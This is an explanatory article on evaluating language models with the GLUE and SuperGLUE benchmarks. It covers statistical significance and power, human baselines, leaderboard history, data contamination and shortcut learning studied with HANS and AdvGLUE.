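A confidence interval for the gap is often more useful than a yes-or-no verdict. For the models in the table, the standard error of the gap is 1.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 5.2. The data are compatible with A being slightly worse or much better. Without the models' answers to individual examples, a reader has to combine the two standard errors, which gives 3.0 points instead of 1.5. Two published RTE development scores near 85 therefore need to differ by about six points before chance is an unlikely explanation. For this reason, Miller encourages researchers to publish paired differences and their standard errors.

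McNemar's test compares two trained models and doesn't account for variation between random seeds. A significant result may only mean that one model had a lucky training run, and training both again with different seeds could give the opposite result.

### How small a difference can GLUE detect?

A test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) show how to estimate it by simulation in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. In their example, a new model is truly 2 points better than the old one, the two agree on 90% of examples, and the test set has 500 examples. For a random example, there is a 6% chance that only the new model is right and a 4% chance that only the old one is. The researcher draws many simulated test sets with these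 probabilities, runs McNemar's test on each and counts how often the result is significant.

The answer is about 25% of the time. With 2,000 examples it would be nearly 80%, the level that researchers usually aim for.

Low power also exaggerates the gaps that turn out significant. In this example, the observed gap must be at least about 2.8 points to be significant, so a true gap of 2 points can pass the test only when chance inflates it. Card and colleagues estimate that the significant results would average nearly 4 points. If researchers publish mainly significant results, published gains on small test sets will be too large.

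The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a test would detect 80% of the time. Card and colleagues estimated it for the GLUE tasks scored by accuracy, using the test-set predictions of ten strong models to estimate how often such models agree. They compared it with the average gain in papers that claimed a new best result. The last column roughly converts the minimum detectable effect to the development sets, assuming it shrinks with the square root of the number of examples.

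| Task | Minimum detectable effect, test set | Average gain claimed | Rough equivalent, development set |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 5.26 | 1.72 | 7.5 |
| MRPC | 1.62 | 0.63 | 3.3 |
| SST-2 | 1.02 | 0.57 | 1.5 |
| RTE | 1.23 | 3.89 | 4.0 |
| QNLI | 0.55 | 1.31 | 0.55 |
| MNLI, matched | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 0.68 | 1.29 | 0.68 |
| QQP | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

On WNLI, MRPC and SST-2, the average claimed gain was too small to detect reliably with the test set. Card and colleagues suggest enlarging MRPC and SST-2 or no longer using them to compare models. RTE's 3,000 test examples look adequate, but even a gain of 4 points is only just detectable on its 277 development examples.

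These figures assume a comparison with the best systems of May 2020, which scored above 90% on every task in the table. Weaker models make more errors and disagree more often, so a difference between them must be larger to stand out from noise. The estimates also leave out variation between seeds, because Card and colleagues did not have enough data on it. The real limits are therefore higher for someone comparing methods with one run each.

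Averaging over several tasks reduces noise but does not remove it. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports the average over seven tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE for a pretrained model and an improved version of it. Changing the fine-tuning seed moved the original model's average from 68.95 to 69.32, a shift of 0.37 points. The improved version was ahead by 0.10 points with one seed and 0.31 with the other. A lead with both seeds is mildly encouraging, but two seeds can't establish a gain smaller than the effect of changing the seed.

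### A protocol for comparing two methods

The following steps suit someone who has to compare a new fine-tuning method with an existing one on GLUE.

1. Before training, compare the gain you expect with the minimum detectable effect. If the gain is smaller, use a larger task or present the result as descriptive. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can calculate how many examples a given difference requires.
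2. Make sure the baseline trains reliably, with bias correction and enough steps. Decide in advance what counts as a failed run, for example a training loss that never falls, and report how many runs of each method failed.
3. Choose settings and checkpoints on data that play no part in the final score. Holding out part of the training set works well for large tasks. For small ones, half of the development set is an option, but it leaves only about 138 RTE examples for the final score and raises the standard error at 85% from 2.1 to 3.0 points.
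4. Give both methods the same number of settings to try and the same seeds. Five seeds are a reasonable minimum, and small tasks need more. If runs have a standard deviation of 2.7 points, as on RTE with the 20-epoch recipe, two averages over five seeds have to differ by almost 4 points to stand out from the variation between runs. With 20 seeds, a difference of about 1.7 points is enough.
5. Report the mean, the standard deviation and the number of seeds for every task.
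6. Test the difference on paired predictions. McNemar's test is suitable for two particular models that someone wants to put to use, and the Multi-Bootstrap for a claim about two methods. More seeds alone are not enough, because every run faces the same 277 examples.
7. Correct for the number of comparisons. With eight independent tasks and a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34% even if the methods are equally good. *evalci* applies standard corrections to all the comparisons, including those that a researcher might prefer to leave out.
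8. Compare the baseline with itself, using two separate groups of seeds. If the analysis finds a "significant" difference there more often than it should, something is wrong with it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a check of this kind.
9. To claim that two methods perform equally well, choose the largest loss you would accept before seeing the results, and check that the whole confidence interval stays within it. In the RTE example, the difference was not significant, but the interval still allowed for one model to be 5 points better than the other.

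## What it means that models passed the human score

The GLUE leaderboard lists a human score of 87.1, and models passed it in the middle of 2019. The human score is an estimate from a sample, like any model's score. It also depends on who the people were, what instructions they had and how much weight each task carries in the average.

### Where the human score comes from

Nangia and Bowman hired workers through the crowdsourcing platform Hybrid. For each task, a worker read short instructions and labelled 20 random examples from the development set, with a button on each page that revealed the correct answers. Workers had to get at least 65% right to continue. This was a weak filter, because workers could press the button and then change their answers.

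The two researchers then drew 500 random test examples per task (145 for WNLI, nearly its whole test set) and had five workers label each one. They took the majority label as the human answer, except on STS-B, where they averaged the five ratings. GLUE's organisers scored the answers privately because the server does not accept partial test sets.

Nangia and Bowman call their estimate conservative because the workers were not experts and had little practice. On CoLA, for example, the workers were asked whether a native speaker had said the sentence, and they scored 66.4, compared with 71.3 for the linguistics doctoral students who judged 200 CoLA sentences for Warstadt and colleagues.

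Majority voting has the opposite effect. If five workers each had an 85% chance of being right and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right 97% of the time. Real workers often make the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller. But the human score of 87.1 comes from the majority votes of five workers, so a typical worker alone would probably score lower.

### Where people lost to BERT

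The table compares people with BERT-large and BigBird, the multi-task version of BERT that led the leaderboard on 24 May 2019.

| Task | People | BERT-large | BigBird |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 60.5 | 65.4 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 95.6 |
| MRPC | 83.6 | 87.4 | 89.7 |
| STS-B | 92.7 | 87.1 | 89.3 |
| QQP | 70.0 | 80.7 | 81.2 |
| MNLI | 92.4 | 86.3 | 87.7 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 92.7 | 95.8 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 70.1 | 85.1 |
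| WNLI | 95.9 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| **GLUE score** | **87.1** | **80.5** | **83.9** |
| Average without WNLI | 85.9 | 82.5 | 86.2 |

BERT scored higher than people on MRPC, QQP and QNLI. Its lead was largest on QQP, where its F1 was 72.1 and the human F1 was 59.5. Nangia and Bowman suspected that the workers had not understood how the dataset separates duplicates from non-duplicates. BERT could learn the distinction from 364,000 labelled pairs, while the workers had only 20 examples and instructions that the researchers had struggled to write.

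Some pairs reprinted in their paper show why. In QQP, a question about preparing for a job interview counts as a duplicate of one about preparing for a *first* job interview. But a question about European countries with mostly free university education for Indians does not count as a duplicate of one about countries with free education for Indian students. In both pairs one question is narrower than the other, and it's hard to think of a short rule that gives both labels.

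To test this explanation, the researchers looked only at examples on which all five workers had agreed. The human score rose from 87.1 to 93.7, both because the remaining examples were easier and because the instructions were more likely to cover them. BERT had learned the labelling rules from data, so it should have benefited only from the easier examples. Its score rose by 3.0 points, compared with 6.6 for people. MRPC and QQP were among the tasks with the largest shifts.

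The difference of 3.6 points probably overstates the effect of unclear rules. The workers' answers decided which examples were kept, so the selection also removed examples where one worker had made a careless mistake, but it did not filter out BERT's mistakes in the same way. On QQP, people still scored below BERT after the selection. The official label contradicted the workers on about 11% of the pairs where all five agreed.

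Nangia and Bowman also gave BERT less training data, to bring its situation closer to that of the workers.

| Labelled examples per task | GLUE score | MNLI, matched | QNLI | QQP, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, all | 80.5 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 72.1 |
| BERT-large, up to 5,000 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 89.2 | 61.0 |
| BERT-large, up to 1,000 | 70.7 | 66.5 | 86.6 | 55.8 |
| BERT-large, up to 500 | 68.5 | 61.8 | 85.7 | 51.2 |
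| People, 20 | 87.1 | 92.0 | 91.2 | 59.5 |

With 1,000 examples or fewer, BERT fell behind people on both MRPC and QQP. Its QNLI score fell much less than its MNLI and QQP scores, perhaps because QNLI's text comes from Wikipedia, which was also part of BERT's pretraining data. With 500 examples, 25 times as many as the workers had, BERT still scored 18.6 points lower than they did overall. The workers could also read instructions in English, while BERT had to infer each task from its labels. But the experiment shows that BERT's near-human scores of 2019 depended on large labelled datasets.

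### The human lead came from one task

In May 2019, BigBird's average score was 3.2 points below the human average, entirely because of WNLI. Across all tasks, its scores added up to 28.8 points less than the human scores. It trailed by 30.8 points on WNLI alone, where it did no better than always giving the most common label. Without WNLI, BigBird's average was slightly higher than the human average, at 86.2 compared with 85.9.

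BigBird's QNLI score comes from the second release of that task, while the human score comes from the first. BERT-large scored 1.6 points higher on the second release. If BigBird gained as much, its eight-task average on the old data would be 86.0, and its lead would shrink from 0.3 points to 0.1. Either lead is too small to mean anything here. The human RTE score, for instance, has a standard error of 1.1 points because it rests on 500 examples.

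People and the best model were level on average across eight tasks, but their scores on individual tasks differed. BigBird was 11 points ahead on QQP and 6 on MRPC, where people had trouble with the labelling rules. People were 8.5 points ahead on RTE and almost 5 on MNLI. Without MRPC, QQP and WNLI, people lead by 89.0 to 86.5. Someone who considers MRPC and QQP unfair to people could therefore say that models had not caught up in May 2019, even without counting WNLI.

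Several research groups had excused their WNLI scores by calling the task broken. Nangia and Bowman disagreed, pointing out that people did better on it than on most other GLUE tasks. The development set does mislead a model that memorises training sentences, but the test set was solvable. By mid-2019, developers had reached 90.4% on it with extra generated training examples. That WNLI score alone would have raised BigBird's overall GLUE score from 83.9 to 86.7.

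### From 70.0 to 91.3

| When | System | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, launch | Best multi-task baseline | 70.0 |
| 2018 | OpenAI's first GPT | 72.8 |
| 2018 | BERT-large | 80.5 |
| 24 May 2019 | BigBird | 83.9 |
| Early July 2019 | XLNet | 88.4 |
| 1 January 2022 | Vega v1 | 91.3 |

XLNet, another pretrained model, was the first in this table to pass the human score of 87.1, although the leading score then beat the human one on only four of the nine tasks. Two and a half years later, there was still no single system on the leaderboard that beat people on every task. *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reprints the top of the leaderboard as of 1 January 2022. The paper's own model, Vega v1, which has 1.3 billion weights, was ahead of people on seven tasks and behind on MNLI and RTE. Microsoft's T-NLRv5,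 with an overall score of 91.2, was ahead on MNLI and RTE, level on WNLI and 0.2 points behind on SST-2.

By then, the top systems differed very little. Nine scored between 90.3 and 91.3, and their WNLI scores, which ranged from 94.5 to 97.9, differed by at most five answers out of 146. Microsoft's *Efficiently and effectively scaling up language model pretraining* announced "human parity" on MNLI because T-NLRv5 had 92.5% accuracy and people had 92.4%. The human figure has a standard error of about one point, so the two were level, but a model with 91.5% would also have been level with people.

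Vega v1 also reached its record WNLI score in an unusual way, by training on the test examples. The team used a fine-tuned model to label these examples, added them to the training set with the predicted labels, trained again and repeated the process. This adapts the model to the 146 examples in the test, though it doesn't reveal their hidden labels. A developer would need a different test set to measure how well the model handles new sentences. Zhong and colleagues describe Vega v1 as the first system to beat people on WNLI, but their table lists an earlier entry with 96.6, above the human 95.9.

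The leaderboard has had so few new entries since 2022 that 91.3 is a reasonable figure for the final top score. Some labels are wrong or debatable, and a model could lose points for giving a better answer than the label, so the remaining 8.7 points don't measure room for improvement.

### SuperGLUE

The GLUE team concluded in 2019 that the benchmark could no longer measure progress among the best models, and built a successor, SuperGLUE. It kept the public leaderboard, the single average score, and GLUE's two hardest tasks, RTE and the pronoun puzzles behind WNLI. The team chose the other six tasks from about 30 proposals by testing a BERT-based model and people on the candidates. They dropped tasks that were too easy for the model or that people could not do without long training.

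The "BERT" column below shows scores for BERT-large with extra training on related data for four of the tasks. Where a task has two metrics, the score is their average.

| Task | What the model has to do | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 79.0 | 89.0 |
| CB | Judge whether a speaker is committed to a claim inside a longer sentence | 87.6 | 97.4 |
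| COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect of an event | 73.8 | 100.0 |
| MultiRC | Mark every correct answer to a question about a paragraph | 47.1 | 66.9 |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name using a news article | 71.7 | 91.5 |
| RTE | Decide whether a text entails a statement | 79.0 | 93.6 |
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same sense in two contexts | 69.5 | 80.0 |
| WSC | Decide whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 64.3 | 100.0 |
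| **Average** | | **71.5** | **89.8** |

The rules are also stricter. Developers may not use the unlabelled test data in any way while building a system, which would rule out Vega v1's method for WNLI. A system may not share information between test examples, which the RoBERTa team's official GLUE entry did when it ranked the candidate sentences in QNLI.

Models also closed the new gap of 18 points. Microsoft reported that its 1.5-billion-weight DeBERTa had passed the human score, with 89.9 for a single model and 90.3 for a combination of models. By 8 October 2022, a 6-billion-weight model called Vega v2 led with 91.3, according to *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution*.

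Scores from the two benchmarks are easy to confuse because the best systems scored around 90 on both. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a retrospective on language models, gives 90.3 as the SuperGLUE score of Google's T5 model, but the 2022 leaderboard lists that as T5's GLUE score. The retrospective also gives a SuperGLUE score of 71.8 for the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, which was given only a few examples in its prompt. This is about the same as the score for fine-tuned BERT in the table above.

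### Recent encoders

GLUE has remained a standard test for small encoders. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* says that many researchers consider GLUE saturated, but still treats it as a good indication of how a small encoder handles common classification tasks. The scores below come from that paper, *Seq vs Seq* and *ModernELECTRA*, and are averages over eight development sets, excluding WNLI.

| Encoder | Released | Weights | Average |
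|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 2018 | 330 million | 85.2 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 2021 | 434 million | 91.4 |
| ModernBERT-base | 2024 | 149 million | 88.4 |
| ModernBERT-large | 2024 | 395 million | 90.4 |
| Ettin, smallest | 2025 | 17 million | 79.2 |
| Ettin, small | 2025 | 68 million | 87.2 |
| Ettin, large | 2025 | 400 million | 90.8 |
| Ettin, largest | 2025 | 1 billion | 91.6 |
| EdgeCoder-31M | 2026 | 31 million | 86.0 |

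These averages aren't directly comparable to the human score of 87.1, which includes WNLI and averages accuracy with F1 on QQP. If we score QQP by accuracy alone and STS-B by Spearman correlation, as in *ModernELECTRA*, the human answers average about 87.2 over the same eight tasks. The small Ettin model matches that score with a fifth as many weights as BERT-large. The comparison is rough because the human answers come from the test sets, while the Ettin team chose its settings on the development sets.

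The largest Ettin encoder, with a billion weights, scores only 0.2 points above a 2021 model with fewer than half as many. GLUE is therefore a poor measure of progress among large encoders, but it still distinguishes small ones. Between 17 and 68 million weights, each doubling in size adds about four points, while going from 400 million to a billion adds 0.8.

An encoder with a high GLUE average can still do poorly on other tasks. DeBERTaV3-base scored 88.1 on GLUE and BERT-base scored 84.7, but after the same training for document search, DeBERTaV3-base scored 20.2 on the search benchmark BEIR and BERT-base scored 38.9. *ModernELECTRA* reports that giving more weight to a training task meant to improve text representations for search raised scores on embedding benchmarks but lowered them on GLUE.

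These models are still useful to companies because encoders are cheap to run on large numbers of documents. *Seq vs Seq* reports 90 million downloads of BERT-base from Hugging Face in March 2025.

### Large generative models

Results for large generative models are scattered and often cover a single task, so there is no good modern counterpart to the 2019 comparison between people and models. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned encoders with prompted models on SST-2. BERT scored 94.5, GPT-4o between 87.0 and 90.5 depending on the prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 91.8 and 94.5. The encoders also cost roughly 10 to 100 times less to run.

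However, the comparison favours BERT. The training, validation and test sets in that experiment add up to 67,349 items, the size of GLUE's SST-2 training file, so the test set is almost certainly a random part of that file. Most items in the file are sentence fragments, and many of them overlap. BERT could therefore train on a phrase and then be tested on part of it, an advantage the prompted models didn't have. Neither generative model is current, so the result doesn't show the most that prompting can achieve.

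Another approach is to turn a generative model into an encoder. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) did this with Google's Gemma and fine-tuned it on each GLUE task. *Seq vs Seq* tested the idea with pairs of models that had the same size, data and training recipe. An encoder with 400 million weights beat a generative model with a billion on MNLI, even after the generative model had received a further 50 billion tokens of encoder-style training. At equal size and with equal data, the encoder design has an advantage on this kind of task, though much larger generative models may make up for it.

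### Who still uses GLUE

Apart from developers of small encoders, most current users need a familiar test for something other than language ability. They often choose a few of the tasks:

- *GRZO* (2026) tests a memory-saving way of fine-tuning on SST-2, MNLI and RTE, along with three tasks from outside GLUE. It scores 79.0 on RTE, compared with 78.6 for an earlier method, a difference of about one example if the test was GLUE's development set.
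- *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) removes selected knowledge from a language model, and uses sentiment, MRPC, RTE and CoLA to check that the model has not lost its general abilities.
- *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* uses five GLUE tasks to evaluate a change in network design.
- *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* evaluates models trained on little text. This is the aim of the BabyLM competition, whose 2026 leaderboard had 129 entries in its Strict-Small category on 8 September.

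The format has also spread to other languages, as in *ltzGLUE* (2026), a benchmark for Luxembourgish.

### GLUE examples in pretraining data

A model's pretraining data may include GLUE's examples, which researchers call contamination. In input contamination, the data contain the sentences but not their labels. In input-and-label contamination, they contain both, so the model can memorise the answers.

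Input contamination is common. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) searched C4, a large collection of web pages, for test examples from GLUE, ignoring differences in capitalisation and punctuation. The share of examples with an exact match ranged from under 2% to over 50% depending on the task, according to *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023). GLUE took its sentences from Wikipedia, news sites and other public sources, so a web crawl can pick up the originals even if nobody has copied the benchmark onto a website.

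Seeing the text of test examples during pretraining can raise a model's scores even without the labels. In an experiment described in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024), researchers pretrained small GPT-2 models from scratch. Some models saw only ordinary text, some also saw the input text of test examples, and some saw the inputs with their answers. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the contaminated models did better on all four test datasets, including SST-2. Repeating the contaminated examples more often did not steadily increase the benefit. These were small models with deliberately added test data, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a large model trained on trillions of words.

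Outsiders cannot easily check a closed model for contamination because they cannot search its training data. Even with access, a search for shared word sequences can miss contaminated examples. In the GPT-2 experiment, the method Meta used for its Llama 2 model did not detect them effectively.

Development scores are more exposed to contamination than scores from GLUE's server, because the development labels have been public since 2018. Newer encoders' pretraining data is also more likely than BERT's to contain labelled examples. Ettin's, for example, includes 16.6 billion tokens from Flan, a collection of datasets rewritten as instructions with answers. Flan includes several GLUE tasks, so Ettin was probably trained on labelled GLUE training examples before fine-tuning. This is legitimate, since fine-tuning uses the same examples anyway, but it may give Ettin some of the benefit of multi-task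 training when its scores are compared with BERT's.

Contamination matters less when a study compares two ways of fine-tuning the same pretrained model, since both start with the same contamination. It can still hide a difference between them, because a poor fine-tuning method may lose fewer points than it would on new text if the model has already memorized many of the answers.

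## Whether a high score shows language understanding

A model that scores 90% on MNLI gives the official label to nine pairs out of ten. We can conclude that it can judge what follows from a text only if we assume that a model without this ability couldn't have scored so high. Researchers have tested this assumption by looking for shortcuts, which are rules that work on the benchmark but don't require the skill the task is meant to test. Most of this work is on MNLI, so there is less evidence about the other tasks.

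### Guessing the label from the hypothesis

An entailment label describes how two sentences relate, so one sentence alone should not reveal it. For *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a classifier on MNLI's hypotheses without their premises. The classifier used only single words, adjacent word pairs and short strings of letters. It labelled 53.9% of the matched test set correctly, while always giving the most common label would get 35.4%. On SNLI, an older dataset of image captions, it got 67.0%.

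The clues came from the habits of the crowdworkers, who had to write a true, a possible and a false sentence for each premise. A quick way to write a false sentence is to negate something, so "no", "never" and "nothing" suggest contradiction. A possible sentence often adds a reason or a detail, so "because" and "popular" suggest neutral. True sentences tend to be vaguer than the premise and contain words such as "some" and "various". The classifier succeeds by combining many weak clues, since each word covers only a small part of the dataset. For example, each of the five words most typical of contradictions appears in fewer than 8% of them.

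Other GLUE tasks may not have these clues. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) trained a similar classifier on RTE's hypotheses, and it scored 47.7%, slightly below chance. But RTE's training set is small, so a classifier might miss clues that are there.

A stronger model may not rely on the clues in MNLI, so Gururangan and colleagues tested this by dividing the test set into easy items, which their classifier had got right, and hard items, which it had got wrong. DIIN, the best of the three models they tested, was trained on complete pairs and scored 87.6% on the easy items and 64.1% on the hard ones.

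This gap of 23.5 points needs careful interpretation because the clues in many hard items point to the wrong label, which misleads a model that gives them even a little weight. The hard group probably also contains more debatable pairs, because when the official label differs from the one the writer intended, the writer's habits still point to the intended label and the classifier gets the item wrong. But a model that used only the classifier's clues would get almost every hard item wrong, so DIIN's 64.1% shows that it was also using the premise.

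The gap is much smaller for recent models. OLMo 3 32B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 93.6% on easy items and 87.4% on hard ones in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's version of the test, without fine-tuning on MNLI. Its error rate was still about twice as high on the hard items.

Removing the easy items from the training data doesn't solve the problem. If developers deleted every contradiction that contains "no", the remaining examples with that word would all be entailment or neutral, and the word would become a clue to those labels. Using language models instead of crowdworkers to write the hypotheses doesn't solve it either. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three language models the instructions that SNLI's crowdworkers had received. A BERT classifier that saw only the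 hypotheses got 86% to 96% of the labels right on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on the human-written one. GPT-4, for example, used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions.

### Taking the premise away from a trained model

In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) fine-tuned models on complete MNLI pairs and deleted the premises only from the development set. RoBERTa then scored 35.2%, XLNet 35.4% and BERT 35.5%, about the same as always giving the most common label. They concluded that these models had learned to relate the two sentences.

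This result is consistent with the classifier's 53.9%. Training on hypotheses alone measures how well the labels can be predicted from the hypotheses, whether or not other models use that information. Deleting the premise at test time measures how a trained model handles input unlike anything in its training. A model might give nearly all such incomplete pairs the same label, which would make its accuracy about 35%, but it could still rely on "never" and "because" when the premise is present.

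Talman and Chatzikyriakidis saw models default to a single label in this way. When they deleted all nouns, the language model Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to at least 96% of the pairs in each of MNLI, RTE and a third dataset. They therefore also used AUC, which isn't affected by a general preference for one answer. AUC is the probability that a model scores a label higher for an item that has it than for one that doesn't. By this measure, language models kept 26% to 51% of their above-chance performance on MNLI without the premises. An accuracy of 35% is thus weak evidence that RoBERTa, XLNet and BERT didn't use the clues.

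### Deleting the nouns

Most people would find it hard to label a pair of sentences without nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured how well models manage by calculating the share of above-chance performance that survives:

*R* = 100 × (*s* − *c*) / (*s₀* − *c*)

Here *s₀* is the normal score, *s* is the score on the altered text and *c* is the score from guessing. RoBERTa normally scores 87.8% on MNLI, where guessing would score 33.3%. Its *R* is 72 when nouns are removed from the text, so it still labels about 72.5% of the pairs correctly.

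The table compares MNLI with ANLI, an entailment dataset whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models. Of the models in the table, only RoBERTa had special training for either task.

| Model | *R* without nouns, MNLI | *R* without nouns, ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |
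| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 43 | 38 |

The evidence points against the explanation that the models had memorised MNLI during pretraining. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public pretraining data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, and found text from only 21% of MNLI's premises, compared with 72% of those in ANLI's first round. The changes lowered scores about as much on items whose text appeared in that data as on other items. The search would have missed reworded copies.

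For a more direct test, they built new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, 168 in MNLI's style and 148 with instructions to avoid the best-known clues. With nouns removed, all eight language models in the study kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). When the researchers instead left only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not" and "never", all seven models they tested kept more of their performance on the items written to avoid the clues. This is the pattern to expect if the models use the clues.

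When the text was complete, the same models correctly answered 93% to 98% of the items without the known clues. They can evidently draw these inferences without the usual clues, even though they use them when they can. However, the new items were easier than MNLI's, and most had their label checked by only one volunteer. Proebsting and Poliak's results also suggest that hypotheses written by language models may contain clues that nobody thought to exclude.

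Deleting every noun lowers RoBERTa's MNLI score by only 15 points, so a fine-tuning method that made the model slightly worse at using nouns might barely change that score.

### HANS: when shared words mislead

A model can also use a shortcut that involves both sentences. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen suspected that models trained on MNLI answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. They described three versions of this rule and counted the MNLI training examples that support or contradict each.

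| Rule: the premise entails ... | Example where the rule fails | Support | Contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| any unbroken string of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| any complete phrase in its grammatical structure | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

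Each row includes the examples in the rows below it. The broadest rule gives the right answer in 89% of the cases where it applies, and those cases make up less than 1% of the training set, so a model that adopts it loses almost no training accuracy. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. A model can get these right by treating that pattern as a sign of contradiction, and otherwise keep the rule.

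The team then built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). For each rule, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it fails, and filled each template 1,000 times, giving 30,000 examples. They chose vocabulary so that any noun could plausibly do or undergo the actions, so a model could not reject a sentence such as "The lawyer visited the doctors" as an unlikely event.

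The smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, got nearly all the entailment examples right and most of the non-entailment examples wrong. It scored 0% on subject-object swaps, where the premise might be "The doctors visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctors". It did better on some other kinds of non-entailment example, such as those with clauses that begin with "if", where it scored 49%.

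HANS sentences are artificial and some are hard to read. Crowdworkers scored 76% on them, although three linguists averaged 97%. But difficulty alone does not explain why nearly all of BERT's errors were false "entailment" answers, since the crowdworkers were about equally accurate on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%).

McCoy and colleagues blamed the training data more than BERT's design. BERT does well on grammar tests that require telling subjects from objects, so it probably had this information but had not learned to use it for inference. When the team added 30,000 new examples built like those in HANS to MNLI's training set, BERT did very well on HANS, but its MNLI test score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. Two models can therefore differ by only 0.3 points on MNLI even when one handles HANS sentences well and the other fails on them.

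The extra training did not always teach BERT a general skill. When the researchers left some kinds of example out of the training, BERT still handled several of them, but it scored 0% on passive sentences that entail the hypothesis. The remaining training examples with passives all had the opposite label, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut.

### One hundred runs of BERT

The 0% on subject-object swaps came from a single fine-tuned model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent. All rows except the first cover HANS examples whose correct answer is "not entailment".

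| Test | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched development set | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| All word-overlap examples | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| Subject-object swaps | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Sentences with an added phrase, such as "behind the manager" | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Passives | 0 | 1 | 4 |

No one could have distinguished these models by their MNLI scores. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the MNLI examples, yet one run could get most of the swaps right while another got none. The training data did not determine how a model would handle the swaps, so the results depended on small random differences between runs.

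A comparison of fine-tuning methods on HANS therefore needs many seeds. The standard deviation between runs was 17 points for subject-object swaps, so with five seeds per method, two averages would have to differ by roughly 25 points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

### Do newer models still fail on HANS?

Newer training runs of BERT have the same weakness. In *UNMASK* (2026), the smaller BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI and 52.4% on HANS, where always answering "entailment" would give 50%. A training method that searches for shortcuts and discourages the model from using them raised the HANS score to 63.8% but lowered the MNLI score to 83.7%, so choosing by MNLI alone would have meant rejecting the more reliable model.

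Small generative models can do just as badly. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with about a billion weights, scored 52.3% with a few examples in its prompt. Larger models have done much better. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI without examples in its prompt. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the best current models would probably score higher.

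Part of this improvement may come from skipping fine-tuning. A prompted model doesn't train on MNLI's labelled pairs just before the test, so it has less opportunity to learn that shared words usually mean entailment. Gemma's result shows, though, that prompting alone is not enough to produce the improvement.

A HANS score can also rise without any improvement in understanding. When Min and colleagues added a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning to GPT-4o's prompt, its HANS score rose from 82% to 87%, but its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences, so the model answered "not entailment" more often. This helps on HANS because most errors there are wrong answers of "entailment". It is therefore best to report accuracy separately for each label.

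### AdvGLUE: examples chosen to make models fail

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, used software to search for small changes to GLUE's development examples that would make models fail. The software replaced words with near-synonyms, introduced typos, rephrased sentences or added distractions such as a meaningless web link. In one QNLI example, splitting "huge" into "hu ge" changed the models' answer. The resulting benchmark, AdvGLUE, covers SST-2, QQP, MNLI, QNLI and RTE. It also includes examples written by people, some of them from ANLI.

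The models in the table had ordinary GLUE training. Both columns show averages.

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 85.8 | 33.7 |
| ELECTRA-large | 93.2 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| T5-large | 90.4 | 56.8 |
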